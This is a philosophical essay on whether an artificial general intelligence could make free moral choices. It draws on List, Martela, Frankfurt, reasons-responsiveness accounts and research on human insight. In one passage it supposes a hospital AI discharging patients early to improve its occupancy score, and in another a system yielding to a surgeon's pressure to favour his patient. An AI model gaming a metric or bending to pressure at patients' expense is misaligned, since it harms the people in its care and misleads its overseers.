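# Could an artificial general intelligence make free moral choices? Insight, creativity and consciousness in human and machine decisions

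## The question and the terms it needs

Free will, broadly defined, is an agent's capacity to choose among alternatives and control what it does. Philosophers have disputed for more than two thousand years whether people have it and what it would require. Now that computer systems take part in decisions in medicine, banking and law, a smaller group of scholars is asking whether a machine could have it too. The hardest version of the question is whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, could make free moral choices, especially those that involve finding an option beyond the ones presented.

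A hospital might let an AI system assign its beds. One evening the system has one free bed and two patients who need it. The staff have entered two options: discharge patient A early, a day after surgery, or turn away patient B, who is waiting in the emergency department. Either option puts a patient at risk. The system proposes a third, which is to move A to the day-surgery recovery room for the night and give B the bed. The recovery room has monitors and a nurse on duty but has no patients after six. If a doctor had thought of this, she would get some credit, and one might well call her choice freer than that of a colleague who chose one of the two listed options. It is much less clear that the system's choice should be called freer too.

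### The sceptical argument

The case against the machine runs as follows.

1. Some free moral choices depend on insight.
2. Insight needs creativity, and perhaps consciousness, that goes beyond following rules.
3. An AGI can only carry out what its program and training fix.
4. So an AGI cannot make those choices.

Premise 1 depends on how insight arises in people, whether it is something they do or something that happens to them, and how much it contributes to moral decisions. Premise 2 raises two separate questions, whether a computation could produce insight and whether a free moral choice requires consciousness. What machines have produced so far is also relevant to this premise. Premise 3 is about choice and its origins. Can a system choose between alternatives if its program determines every step? Does it matter if one process supplies the options and another picks among them? Could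 engineers build free choice in, or would it have to emerge, in a weak or strong sense, from a complex system?

The word "some" in premise 1 limits the argument considerably. If every premise is true, the bed system did not freely choose the recovery room. But choosing between discharging A and turning B away takes no insight, so the argument does not rule out a machine making that choice freely. Most moral choices are of this ordinary sort, such as whether to repay a loan or tell a friend the truth. So the argument, even if sound, does not prove that an AGI lacks free will. Refuting it would not prove that an AGI has free will either, since the AGI might lack it for some other reason.

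There is also a gap between premise 2, which is about *following rules*, and premise 3, which is about what program and training *fix*. These are not obviously the same. The idea that rules exclude creativity is old. Kant held that a genius does not follow rules but produces the works from which others extract them. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) sets out the philosopher Berys Gaut's distinction between an algorithm, an exact plan that specifies both the outcome and the path to it, and a heuristic, a rule of thumb that leaves room for judgement. Only the exact plan threatens creativity. Nobody who wrote or trained the bed system had a plan that included the recovery room. A defender of the argument can answer that the arithmetic inside the machine is as exact a plan as there could be, whatever its makers foresaw. That may be so, but the argument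 then needs the further, controversial premise that a system running on fixed arithmetic must be following rules in the way that excludes creativity.

Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, defends premises 2 and 3 in a strong form. He argues that AI systems recombine what people have made, while people can conceive of something unprecedented, as Leonardo da Vinci did with the flying machine when there were birds and machines but no machines that flew. He also argues that whatever a machine does is the "passive result" of its input and instructions. In his view, adding chance does not help, because a computer wired to a decaying radioactive nucleus, so that its next state was not settled in advance, would still have no power of its own to redirect what happens. He holds that only a unified being that persists through change has that power, and he concludes that in people it comes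 from an immaterial soul.

Menuge's cases come mostly from logic, invention and psychotherapy rather than from moral dilemmas, so premise 1 needs separate support. His defence of premise 3 rests on a view of what any physical system is, and he accepts that this view covers the brain. For anyone who thinks people are entirely physical, the argument therefore rules out human freedom as well as the machine's. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that if people have free will even though each of their cells is a mindless mechanism, then having mindless parts does not by itself rule out free will in an AI system.

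Language models prompt most of this debate today. These are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and reason in steps. People disagree about whether any of them is an AGI. List cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who expect later generations to recognise the most advanced current models as the first true examples of AGI. List also cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sees current AI as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence.

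### Insight, creativity and consciousness

Insight is the sudden arrival of a solution, or of a new way of seeing a problem, often after a period of being stuck. In moral insight, someone sees a morally relevant feature, or a morally better option, that they had missed. The doctor who thinks of the recovery room has this kind of insight, asking where two people can safely sleep instead of which patient gets the bed.

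Menuge uses the word "insight" differently, to mean understanding *why* a truth is true. This kind of insight need not be sudden, since a student may come to understand a proof slowly, and an idea that arrives in a flash may be wrong. A machine might likewise produce the recovery-room option without understanding why it is better than sending A home. Evidence that machines come up with good new ideas therefore does not settle whether they understand them, nor does an argument that they lack understanding rule out their producing such ideas.

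Creativity is the production of something new and valuable. The product need only be new to its creator. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first. Likewise, the doctor's idea is no less hers if the hospital across town uses its recovery room this way every week. Many philosophers think creativity requires more, but they disagree about what. One proposal is spontaneity, meaning that the creator must not have foreseen the result. Another is the agency condition, under which a product is creative only if it comes from an agent's own activity. A snowflake can be intricate, beautiful and unlike any other, but few people would call it creative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agency condition has more explicit support among philosophers than the rival proposals about process, though only a handful support it. Many theorists, including the psychologists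 whose definitions the entry surveys, do not mention it.

The agency condition can make the sceptical argument circular. Suppose someone says that the bed system was not creative because no agent produced its proposal, and then that it made no free choice because it was not creative. The first step already assumes that the system is not the sort of thing that acts and chooses, which is the point in dispute. Creativity and freedom are also connected in the other direction. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that free will appears to be a condition on deserving credit for one's accomplishments, including creative work. A sceptic who relies on premise 2 therefore needs to say what the machine's process lacks without using the word "agent".

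Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. Premise 2 includes it only with a "perhaps", because philosophers disagree about whether it belongs there. Trumbull, in *Consciousness is the only truly creative thing in the universe*, treats it as the source of novelty. List treats consciousness and free will as separate, because one can describe free will from the outside, by what a system can do, whereas consciousness exists only from the subject's own point of view. Not everyone who denies machines free will does so because machines feel nothing. Calì (2023), in *The cognitive capacity of free will*, holds that free will is specific to human beings and that AI cannot reproduce it, yet argues that one can discuss whether a machine acts freely without first settling whether it is conscious.

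### Three positions on free will

Talk of free will is notoriously muddled, which an essay in Towards AI gives as one reason the debate about AI has got nowhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) entry starts from a significant kind of control over one's actions and leaves open whether this requires the freedom to do otherwise or a power of self-determination. List is more definite and proposes three conditions: acting on goals and beliefs, having alternatives, and controlling what one does. Three general positions underlie such definitions, and the bed system looks quite different at first under each.

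Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. They tend to start from distinctions that people already draw. A court treats a planned crime differently from harm that a sleepwalker causes, and, as List remarks, the judge does not require that the defendant could have broken the laws of nature. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers, reported on PhilPeople's *Free will* page, 59.16% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Compatibilism seems to help the case for machine freedom, because producing the same proposal every time from the same starting state would not by itself count against the bed system. A compatibilist would ask, for example, whether the system weighed the options, and whether it would have proposed something else if A had been sicker or the recovery room had been full. The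 system may fail those tests. The survey question was also not about machines, so the 59% is not a count of philosophers who think an AI could be free.

Libertarianism (unrelated to the political view of the same name) is the view that free will exists and requires that some choices are not fixed in advance. In the survey, 18.83% of respondents accepted or leaned toward it. A strictly deterministic program seems to lack free will in this sense, because its total state allows only one next step. Adding a random number generator does not obviously help. If a random draw settles whether A goes home or B is turned away, the outcome was open, but it is hard to see that the system settled it. Libertarians want the agent to settle the outcome, and Menuge's complaint about the radioactive nucleus is a version of this demand. The demand is not easy to meet for people either. A libertarian who does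 not believe in souls has to explain what an undetermined event in a brain has that an undetermined event in a chip lacks.

Free-will sceptics, 11.21% of respondents, think that nobody has the free will that praise and blame would require. Some reason that determinism is true and rules it out. Others add that indeterminism would be no better, since it makes action too much a matter of chance (PhilPapers, *Free will skepticism*). Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, presents a strong argument that nothing can be truly morally responsible, and observes that the experience of choosing leaves many people convinced of their own responsibility whatever philosophers argue. On this view the bed system did not choose freely, but neither would the doctor have, and being built by engineers does not make the system any less free than the doctor. A consistent free-will sceptic has to reject premise 1 of the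 argument against the machine, because it assumes that there are free moral choices.

### Free will, moral agency, responsibility and moral concern

Suppose that A's blood pressure drops during the night in the recovery room. Free will concerns whether the system could have chosen something else and whether the choice was under its control. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and whose acts one can judge right or wrong, so moral agency concerns whether the system treated A's and B's welfare as reasons or merely kept down a count of patients without beds. Moral responsibility concerns whether anybody should blame the system, as opposed to the hospital or the firm that sold it. If the hospital deletes the system the next morning, whether it has wronged the system depends on whether the system is owed moral concern, meaning that its interests count for their own sake.

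Writers on AI often treat these as the same thing, partly because many philosophers define one of them in terms of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, offers a neutral starting definition of free will as the control over one's conduct that moral responsibility requires. List separates the two. For him, free will is a descriptive notion that helps to explain behaviour, and great apes plausibly have it. Responsibility is a normative notion that requires both free will and moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral thinking that other animals largely lack. List's distinction seems more useful for discussing machines, because it allows for a system that controls its choices but understands nothing about what makes them right or wrong.

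Floridi, whom Calì quotes at length, allows that an artificial agent can be causally accountable for an evil without being morally responsible for it, as an earthquake can. Unlike an earthquake, the agent is autonomous and can learn, but people design, use and control it, and he holds them responsible, much as an owner is responsible for a dog.

The dog also shows that moral concern is separate from responsibility, because people owe it some consideration but do not hold it morally responsible. In *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, an extract from her book on AI, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden considers a human-level AGI. She says that whether people felt obliged to respect its interests would depend largely on whether they thought it had phenomenal consciousness, including felt emotions. To decide whether they would judge its actions morally, she asks whether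 praise and blame could affect its decisions, as they affect a child's. The AGI would have the same resources for planning, ranking preferences and imagining alternatives that make people freer than crickets, so she thinks it would seem to be free unless free choice also requires phenomenal consciousness. But telling its free choices from its constrained ones would require making sense of the idea that it had motives that mattered to it, which Boden says is a very big "if".

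## Free will as a capacity to choose between alternatives

An engineer could in principle explain why the bed system proposed the recovery room by listing every arithmetic operation that led to the proposal. A nurse would explain it differently. The system wanted a bed for both patients, it knew that the recovery room was empty after six, and so it suggested moving A there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the nurse's approach the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance treats a thing as an agent with beliefs and desires, works out what such an agent ought to do, and predicts that the thing will do it. Dennett contrasted it with the physical stance, which works from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, and with the design stance, which works from what its makers meant it to do. (An alarm clock will ring at seven because somebody set it to.)

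People take the intentional stance towards one another all the time and could hardly manage without it. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List imagines successfully asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross. It would be extremely hard to describe what the two journeys have in common in physical terms, since the neurons, muscle movements and streets all differ. It is easy in intentional terms, because each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

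Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is, by definition, an intentional system. That makes agency seem to depend on the observer. List keeps Dennett's method but treats the success of an intentional explanation as evidence of agency, just as the success of explanations citing gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He compares it to a driving licence, which is a good sign that somebody can drive but is not the ability itself. On List's view, people who find it useful to treat a machine as an agent could still be wrong that it is one, a possibility that Dennett's definition rules out.

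### The three conditions

List's first condition for free will is *intentional agency*, which means the system must act towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Neither definition mentions feelings. The bed system's record of which rooms are empty could count as a belief, and its ranking of possible arrangements could count as a desire.

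The condition of *alternative possibilities* requires that the agent could take more than one course of action. List thinks that anyone who accepts the first condition must also accept this one. To explain why a woman voted for a certain party, a political scientist assumes that she had several parties to choose from, compared them in light of what she wanted, and chose on that basis. The explanation depends on her having had those options. Questions about machines have the same form, as when investigators ask after a crash why the self-driving car drove on rather than stopping.

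*Causal control* requires that the agent's mental states make the difference to what it does. List spells this out with two counterfactuals, both of which must be true:

1. If the agent did not have the mental state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the mental state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote "yes", he would not have raised it, and with the same intention in a slightly different meeting, he would still have raised it. But raising his arm did not depend on the exact state of his brain. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, he would have been in a different brain state and would still have intended to vote "yes" and raised his arm. List therefore counts the intention as the cause, though he accepts that some brain state has to implement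 it.

Engineers could run the same test on the bed system. They would look for an internal state that represents the goal of giving each patient a monitored bed, remove it, and see whether the proposal disappears. Then they would keep the goal, vary the numerical details, and see whether the proposal remains. If both happened, the goal would control the proposal in List's sense.

List also gives a rule for when to ascribe the three conditions to a system. We should do so only when viewing the system as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than not viewing it that way. The same rule applies to people, apes and machines. It also places free will in the whole system that chooses, so crediting the hospital's computer with free will would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to say that a person's brain votes.

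### Determinism and a toy system

The obvious difficulty is with alternatives, since the total state of a deterministic program allows only one next step.

List's reply depends on distinguishing levels of description, and a very small system is enough to show how. Suppose the bed system has not yet thought of the recovery room. At the *micro-level*, the level of individual binary operations, it can be in one of two states, *m*₁ and *m*₂. At the *macro-level*, the level of beliefs and goals, both count as the same state, "weighing the options". Fixed laws govern what happens next:

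- *m*₁ always leads to "discharge A".
- *m*₂ always leads to "turn B away".

Each of the micro-states *m*₁ and *m*₂ allows only one future. Given only that the system is weighing the options, two futures are possible, because the macro-state is compatible with either micro-state. The system is therefore deterministic at the micro-level and indeterministic at the macro-level, without violating any law. List's own model has six time steps and up to three micro-states for each macro-state. Its macro-histories branch repeatedly, while its micro-histories never branch. He argues that the macro-level is the right place to look for alternatives because free will is a matter of agency.

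Many people at first think this is a trick. A playing card face down on a table is already red or black, and saying it "could be either" means only that nobody has looked. Likewise, if the system is in *m*₁, A is going home, and the second future exists only for an observer who does not know the micro-state.

List has three answers. First, he says that scientists normally treat something as real if their best theories of a subject cannot do without it and it conflicts with nothing else in science. Economists treat unemployment as real, for example, although it is not part of particle physics. Theories of human behaviour cannot do without options, so options should count as real too. Second, he says that the objection only repeats what he has already granted, that *m*₁ fixes the outcome. Macro-level indeterminism is by definition about what the *macro-state* fixes. Third, he doubts that there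 has to be a bottom level that takes precedence over the others. He has shown with Marcus Pivato that an endless hierarchy of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is coherent. In such a world it would make no sense to ask whether things are deterministic without specifying a level.

The appeal to definitions is correct but will not persuade many objectors, who can agree that the macro-state leaves two futures open but deny that this is the kind of openness freedom needs. The endless hierarchy is hypothetical, as List says, and our world may well have a bottom level, so the case rests mainly on his realism about options. That argument is respectable, though it relies heavily on the social sciences. It would also apply to a machine whose micro-state technicians can read and copy, which nobody can do with a brain. If they restarted the bed system from *m*₁ a thousand times,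 they would get "discharge A" every time. For List this makes no difference, because what matters is which level explains the choice, not which level someone can inspect.

Branching alone does not amount to choice. A tossed coin, described as "in the air", also has two possible futures, and no one thinks it chooses. List agrees that free will takes more than this, and distinguishes the indeterminism of chance from the indeterminism of having options. But Alfred Mele worries that List inherits the libertarians' problem with chance, because a psychological state compatible with either outcome does not settle that A should go home. List answers that an agent can endorse one option and act on that endorsement while still having had another option available. The toy system as described does not meet this condition, because nothing about its "weighing" favours either patient. It would need a reason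 to prefer discharging A, and that preference would have to make the difference to what it did.

Gideon Rosen asks whether explanations of behaviour need real options or only options that the agent believes it has. List replies that decision theorists have a separate term, "consideration set", for the options an agent pays attention to, and that this term would be pointless if there were no other options. It follows that the recovery room was an option all evening, even when the staff typed in their two options, and not only once it was noticed.

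### Martela's two agents

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, thinks some machines already meet all three conditions. His 2025 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* considers two agents built on language models, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. One is Voyager, which plays the building game Minecraft. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

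Voyager is a real system, so its workings can be checked against the conditions. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that uses an automatic curriculum, "driven by curiosity", to choose its own next task instead of breaking down a goal it was given. The agent writes a program for the task, runs it in the game, and revises it using error messages, feedback from the game and its own check of whether the task succeeded. It stores programs that work in a library for later use. The agent runs on GPT-4, a language model that the designers could query but not look inside. *Voyager* claims that the agent explores and makes discoveries without human intervention.

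Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either agent is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and lets its intentions guide its behaviour, according to the abstract of his paper reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*. As evidence of agency, he points out that such systems set their own goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics to what they perceive. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that an agent can have alternatives without escaping causality, provided that deliberation and foresight give it more than one real option. Control requires that the agent's actions come from its own states or intentions and not from chance or outside coercion. Martela calls the result "functional free will" and separates it from "physical free will", in which an agent's intentions would alter physical causal chains. He does not claim that either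 agent is conscious.

Voyager is much better evidence than the drone, which is invented and can do whatever its inventor says it can. Even for Voyager, "only viable" seems too strong. The design stance can explain why Voyager explores at all, because its designers built the curriculum to maximise exploration. But it does not explain why Voyager made a particular tool before setting off for a particular cave, and here it is natural to cite what Voyager was trying to do. Martela seems to allow for this difference. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, he accepts that AI agents may have less freedom than people over their overarching purposes, but regards this as a difference of degree. The same summary mentions that the agents make different choices in similar situations, but this is weak evidence of alternatives, because a system that picked its actions at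 random would do so too.

List welcomes Martela's paper but is more cautious. He tries to define what free will in AI would be, and leaves open whether any current system has it. He also avoids the phrase "functional free will" because it suggests a lesser version of the real thing, and he thinks free will was never a physical property. Dennett, whose work is the starting point for both, warned in an essay for *The Atlantic* that creating "counterfeit digital people", machines that pass for people, could destroy civilisation (discussed in Schliesser 2023, *Counterfeit digital persons*). It is unclear from the word "counterfeit" which of the three conditions, if any, he thought such machines failed.

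### Thermostats, prompts and unstable beliefs

If free will only requires picking the best option by some standard, then a chess program has it, because it considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. A thermostat would have it too, since we can describe it as believing that the room is too cold, wanting it warmer and choosing to switch on the heating. List calls this result counterintuitive and uses his rule to block it. We can describe the chess program equally well as a mechanism that takes each board position to exactly one next position, and the thermostat is simpler still. Talk of choice adds nothing in either case, so we should not ascribe free will to them. But we have no workable description of people, or perhaps of a sufficiently complex AI system, that leaves out choice.

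The reply awkwardly implies that a system could lose its free will because our tools improved. What counts as "workable" depends partly on those tools, and researchers who learned to read a network's inner workings might one day explain it without mentioning goals. List can answer that the explanation was only ever evidence of free will, and that better evidence would show the system had never been free. He says something similar about people, since he would give up his conclusion if science stopped needing choice to explain human behaviour. Both attributions of free will are provisional, but the one to machines is probably less secure because engineers can take machines apart.

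Another objection is that most AI systems do nothing until somebody tells them to. A self-driving car, for example, stays in the garage until it gets a destination. Sven Nyholm concludes that we should see such machines as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them, not as acting on their own. List answers that a system may have free will only while it is making choices and be dormant otherwise, like a hibernating animal. Some tasks also last a long time, and he imagines a drone that guards a coastline for months and has to respond to threats that nobody defined in advance. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. In these terms, a prompt starts the agency but does not supply the architecture. A request from outside does not make a choice unfree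 either, just as a doctor does not lose her freedom when a patient asks for help.

The most serious of these objections is that language models may have no stable beliefs to act on. The same model can give inconsistent answers to different users, and critics have called such systems "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce text that fits the statistics of their training without understanding it. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal beliefs might be very helpful for predicting text, so training for prediction could produce them as a by-product. Whether it has done so is, in their view, largely an empirical question. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models represent places and dates in a way that stays stable when the wording of the prompt changes, and identified individual "space neurons" and "time neurons".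 This is good evidence of something like beliefs about places and dates, but not of stable goals. Without stable goals, the bed system might protect patient A and then sacrifice her an hour later because a nurse had phrased the request differently.

### Luther and whether alternatives matter

When the Church told Martin Luther to reaffirm or renounce his criticisms, he reaffirmed them and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett took him at his word. If Luther really could not have done otherwise, and we still regard the choice as free and his own, then free will does not need alternatives, only that he was the author of what he did.

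List thinks Luther could have recanted. He could not have done so without abandoning his values, and he was not prepared to abandon them, but that is how a person describes an option he firmly rejects. The same goes for a man who never drinks alcohol. His friends can predict what he will order, and he still has a choice each time he sits down in a restaurant. This seems right about the literal Luther, who was physically able to say "I recant". It does less to answer Dennett's general point. We can imagine a Luther whose convictions ran so deep that he could not have brought himself to say the words, and it is not obvious that he deserves less credit. (The libertarian Robert Kane would ask whether this Luther had formed his character through earlier choices that were open.)

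Suppose the bed system never turns away an emergency patient. It might evaluate turning B away, rank that option last because of the danger to B, and reject it every time. Or a filter might delete the option before the system compares anything. The outputs could be identical, but on List's view only the first system has an alternative that it reliably rejects, as Luther did. On Dennett's view, the second system's refusal belongs to whoever wrote the filter, and this counts against the system. The two philosophers would therefore sort these systems in the same way, although they disagree about what freedom requires.

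### Wanting to want

If alternatives are not what matters, something else must distinguish Luther from a man acting under compulsion. Harry Frankfurt, who had argued in 1969 that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise, proposed in 1971 that a person has free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. People desire things such as a drink or a promotion, but they also have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects, so his will is not free. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has no preference about which of its desires moves it and follows whichever is strongest.

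The bed system appears to be a wanton. It may have several goals, such as filling beds and avoiding readmissions, but nothing in the story suggests that it has a preference about which of them should move it. To pass Frankfurt's test, an AGI would have to represent its own goals as things that move it, prefer to be moved by some of them rather than others, and act on that preference. It would pass if, for example, it discovered that it had been discharging patients early to improve its occupancy score, preferred not to be moved by the score, and stopped for that reason. A statement that it would rather be honest than efficient would not show that it met the test, since a language model can produce that sentence whether or not any such preference affects what it does. List's two counterfactuals offer a better test. If engineers removed the higher-order preference and the early discharges resumed,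 that would be some evidence that the preference had been preventing them.

A well-known weakness of Frankfurt's account is that it seems to lead to a regress. If I can be alienated from my craving, I can presumably also be alienated from my wish to be rid of it, so I seem to need a third desire to back up the second, and a fourth to back up the third. Gary Watson objected that adding levels does not explain why a desire at any level counts as the person's own. The problem is especially clear for machines, because a developer could install the higher preference as easily as the lower one. Philosophers who use manipulation arguments claim that a choice resulting from preferences installed in this way is not free, even if the higher and lower preferences agree.

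### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the mechanism that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, would respond to reasons for and against the action in other situations. They do not require that the agent could have done otherwise in the actual situation. Responding to reasons involves two abilities, and they set a different standard for each.

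The mechanism must be *receptive*, which means that it recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular pattern that an outsider can understand. It must also be *reactive*, which means that it acts on the reasons it recognises in at least one possible case. A clerk might accept bribes although he knows it is wrong, but refuse one if a policeman were watching. His way of deciding can therefore respond to a reason to refuse, and he is responsible for the bribes he takes. Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the agent's own. Over time, and on the basis of evidence, the agent must have come to see himself as someone whose choices affect the world and who is a fair target for praise and blame.

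In one respect a machine is easier to examine than a person. Nobody can rerun the clerk's decision with a policeman present, but engineers can rerun the same version of the bed system with the recovery room full, the nurse off sick, or A in need of oxygen. Reactivity would be easy to show. Showing receptivity to moral reasons would take a much larger set of cases, including some with irrelevant changes, such as a different surname, that should not affect the decision. A system that stopped moving patients when they were in pain, but still moved them when they were terrified, would need an intelligible reason for the difference. Ownership is the hardest part. An AGI would need to have come to see itself as answerable for its choices from evidence about what it does, and not merely say so because its training data told it to.

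At least one study has tried to test language models along these lines. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave them moral dilemmas with the temperature set to zero, which removes random sampling, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Porter then introduced new factors, including personal relationships and social pressure, and invited the models to reconsider. Porter counts adjusting to new information or to a recognised inconsistency as reasons-responsiveness. Porter said in advance that unchanging answers would refute the hypothesis, and reports that the models did adjust.

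The result fits compatibilism in one way, because it shows that a system with no randomness in its output can still change its answer when the considerations change. But an agent that gives way to social pressure may be responding to the wrong thing. If a surgeon presses the bed system to favour his own patient and the system complies, Porter's test would register a change in its judgement, whereas Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the system had recognised a reason. To distinguish recognising a reason from giving way to pressure, an experimenter would need to decide beforehand which changes should alter the answer.

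Under a reasons-responsiveness account, free will may also extend to more entities than people expect. List reports Kendy Hess's argument that corporations act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own, and therefore act freely and are morally responsible. List reaches a similar conclusion about corporate free will from his three conditions, and thinks the parallel supports his view of AI. Readers who find corporate free will absurd may conclude that the conditions are incomplete.

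### The objection that List asks for too little

A 2026 critique by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, says what that might be. They accept that List's conditions are necessary but argue that they are not sufficient, because they describe only a system's ability to choose and adapt without someone supervising it moment by moment. They propose three levels:

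1. *Functional autonomy*: the system pursues fixed ends flexibly. They put self-driving cars and current language models here.
2. *Strong free will*: the system can also revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values. They argue that this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.
3. *Moral responsibility*: the system is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons, so that praise and blame make sense.

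Their motive is partly practical, since they fear that if a complex AI system counts as free, its developers will say that the system made the decision, not them. But List does not think freedom alone makes a system responsible, since he also requires moral agency, and Martela says that the developer of a drone still carries the main responsibility for it. The excuse is weak even if the system is free, because responsibility can be shared. A manager who pressures an employee into cutting corners is partly to blame even if the employee acted freely.

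They also accuse List of rejecting emergence and treating macro-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power. Yet List calls free will an emergent, higher-level phenomenon and argues at length that intentions cause actions. One can doubt his argument, but they attribute the opposite view to him.

Their point about goals is stronger. They borrow from Kane the idea that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and say that a goal coded by a developer does not qualify. List answers that nobody controls everything that formed their character, so such a condition would rule out human free will too. However, being able to revise one's ultimate goals is a more modest requirement than being their original source, and people do sometimes meet it. A man who has lived for his career may decide after an illness that it was never worth it, and this seems to involve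 more freedom than choosing cleverly between two jobs.

It is less clear what it means to revise an ultimate goal "on the basis of values". If the man gave up his career for his children, perhaps they were his deeper goal all along and he changed only the means. The critique faces the same regress as Frankfurt here. It also requires both the ability to revise goals and the capacity to feel, although a system could conceivably rewrite its own goals without feeling anything. The Sharif philosophers would deny that such a system had strong free will, because they think caring about a value takes emotion. The bed system fails to reach their second level for a simpler reason, since nothing anyone could tell it would lead it to give up finding beds.

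## How insight happens in people, and whether it is something they do

The doctor chooses to use the recovery room, but the idea of using it comes to her without her choosing it. It may come after she has stared at the list of beds for ten minutes, or after she has given up and gone for a coffee. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument says that some free moral choices depend on insight, yet the arrival of the idea seems to be the part of her evening that she controlled least.

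### Poincaré's omnibus and Maier's strings

The standard description of how such ideas come has four stages. Graham Wallas set them out in 1926, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. During *preparation* a person works on a problem deliberately, often until she is stuck. During *incubation* she turns to something else. *Illumination* is the moment the idea comes, and during *verification* she checks it.

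Poincaré spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. Then, after coffee kept him awake one night, he proved that they did. He went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. In a passage Stokes quotes in *Empirical treatments of imagination and creativity*, Poincaré says that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea. He felt certain at once, went on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

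He wrote this more than twenty-five years later, and he was not a typical thinker. Stokes also warns that people seldom go through the stages in order, because they move back and forth between them. Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul developed a newer version of the model that separates the *generation* of an idea from *insight*, the conscious experience of having it. In this version, an idea can form some time before the person notices it.

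In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier published an experiment that suggests people may notice little of what leads them to an insight. He asked people to tie together the ends of two strings that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The room also contained a few ordinary objects, including a pair of pliers. One solution was to tie the pliers to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a string as if by accident, making it sway. Many then found the solution, often within a minute, but few mentioned the swaying string when he asked how they had found it. One, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging across a river.

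Ammalainen and Moroshkina (2022), in *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, found something similar with anagrams. They gave people hints that the people could not report afterwards. True hints raised the rate of insight solutions, and false hints lowered the chance of finding the right answer. So when people sincerely explain where an idea came from, they may be guessing.

### What people notice before the answer comes

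Maier's subjects could not say where their solution had come from. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people can tell that they are getting close to a solution. They used classic insight puzzles, such as finding the day on which water lilies cover half a lake if they double in area every day and cover the whole lake on day 60. (The answer is day 59.) For comparison, they used multistep puzzles in one experiment and school algebra in another. Every 15 seconds, people marked how close they felt to the answer on a line from "cold" to "hot". The ratings climbed gradually during the last minute before people solved an algebra problem, but with insight puzzles they hardly rose until people had the answer.

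The second experiment also asked students to rank five problems they had not yet solved by how likely they were to solve them. The 48 students with usable data did this fairly well for algebra, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with their results. For insight puzzles the correlation was 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. How often other students solved an insight puzzle predicted a student's success much better than the student's own ranking did, with a correlation of 0.77. The students also expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%.

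Later findings on warmth ratings are mixed. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) reports that ratings rose more sharply when people solved a riddle with an aha experience than without one. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe) reports no such difference among 51 people asked to work out magic tricks. The ratings also measure only what people know about their progress, so a sudden rise may follow gradual progress they hadn't noticed.

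Brain recordings offer a way around this limitation. Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, gave people three words, such as *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*, and asked for a fourth that goes with each (*apple*). After each solution, people said whether it had come with insight, so the researchers could compare two ways of solving the same kind of problem instead of comparing lily pond puzzles with algebra. In the scanner, 13 people solved 59% of the problems and reported insight for 56% of their solutions. A region of the right temporal lobe that helps to connect distantly related words was more active for solutions with insight than for those without, in 12 of the 13 people. In a separate group, scalp electrodes detected a burst of high-frequency activity over the same area, beginning 0.3 seconds before insight solutions.

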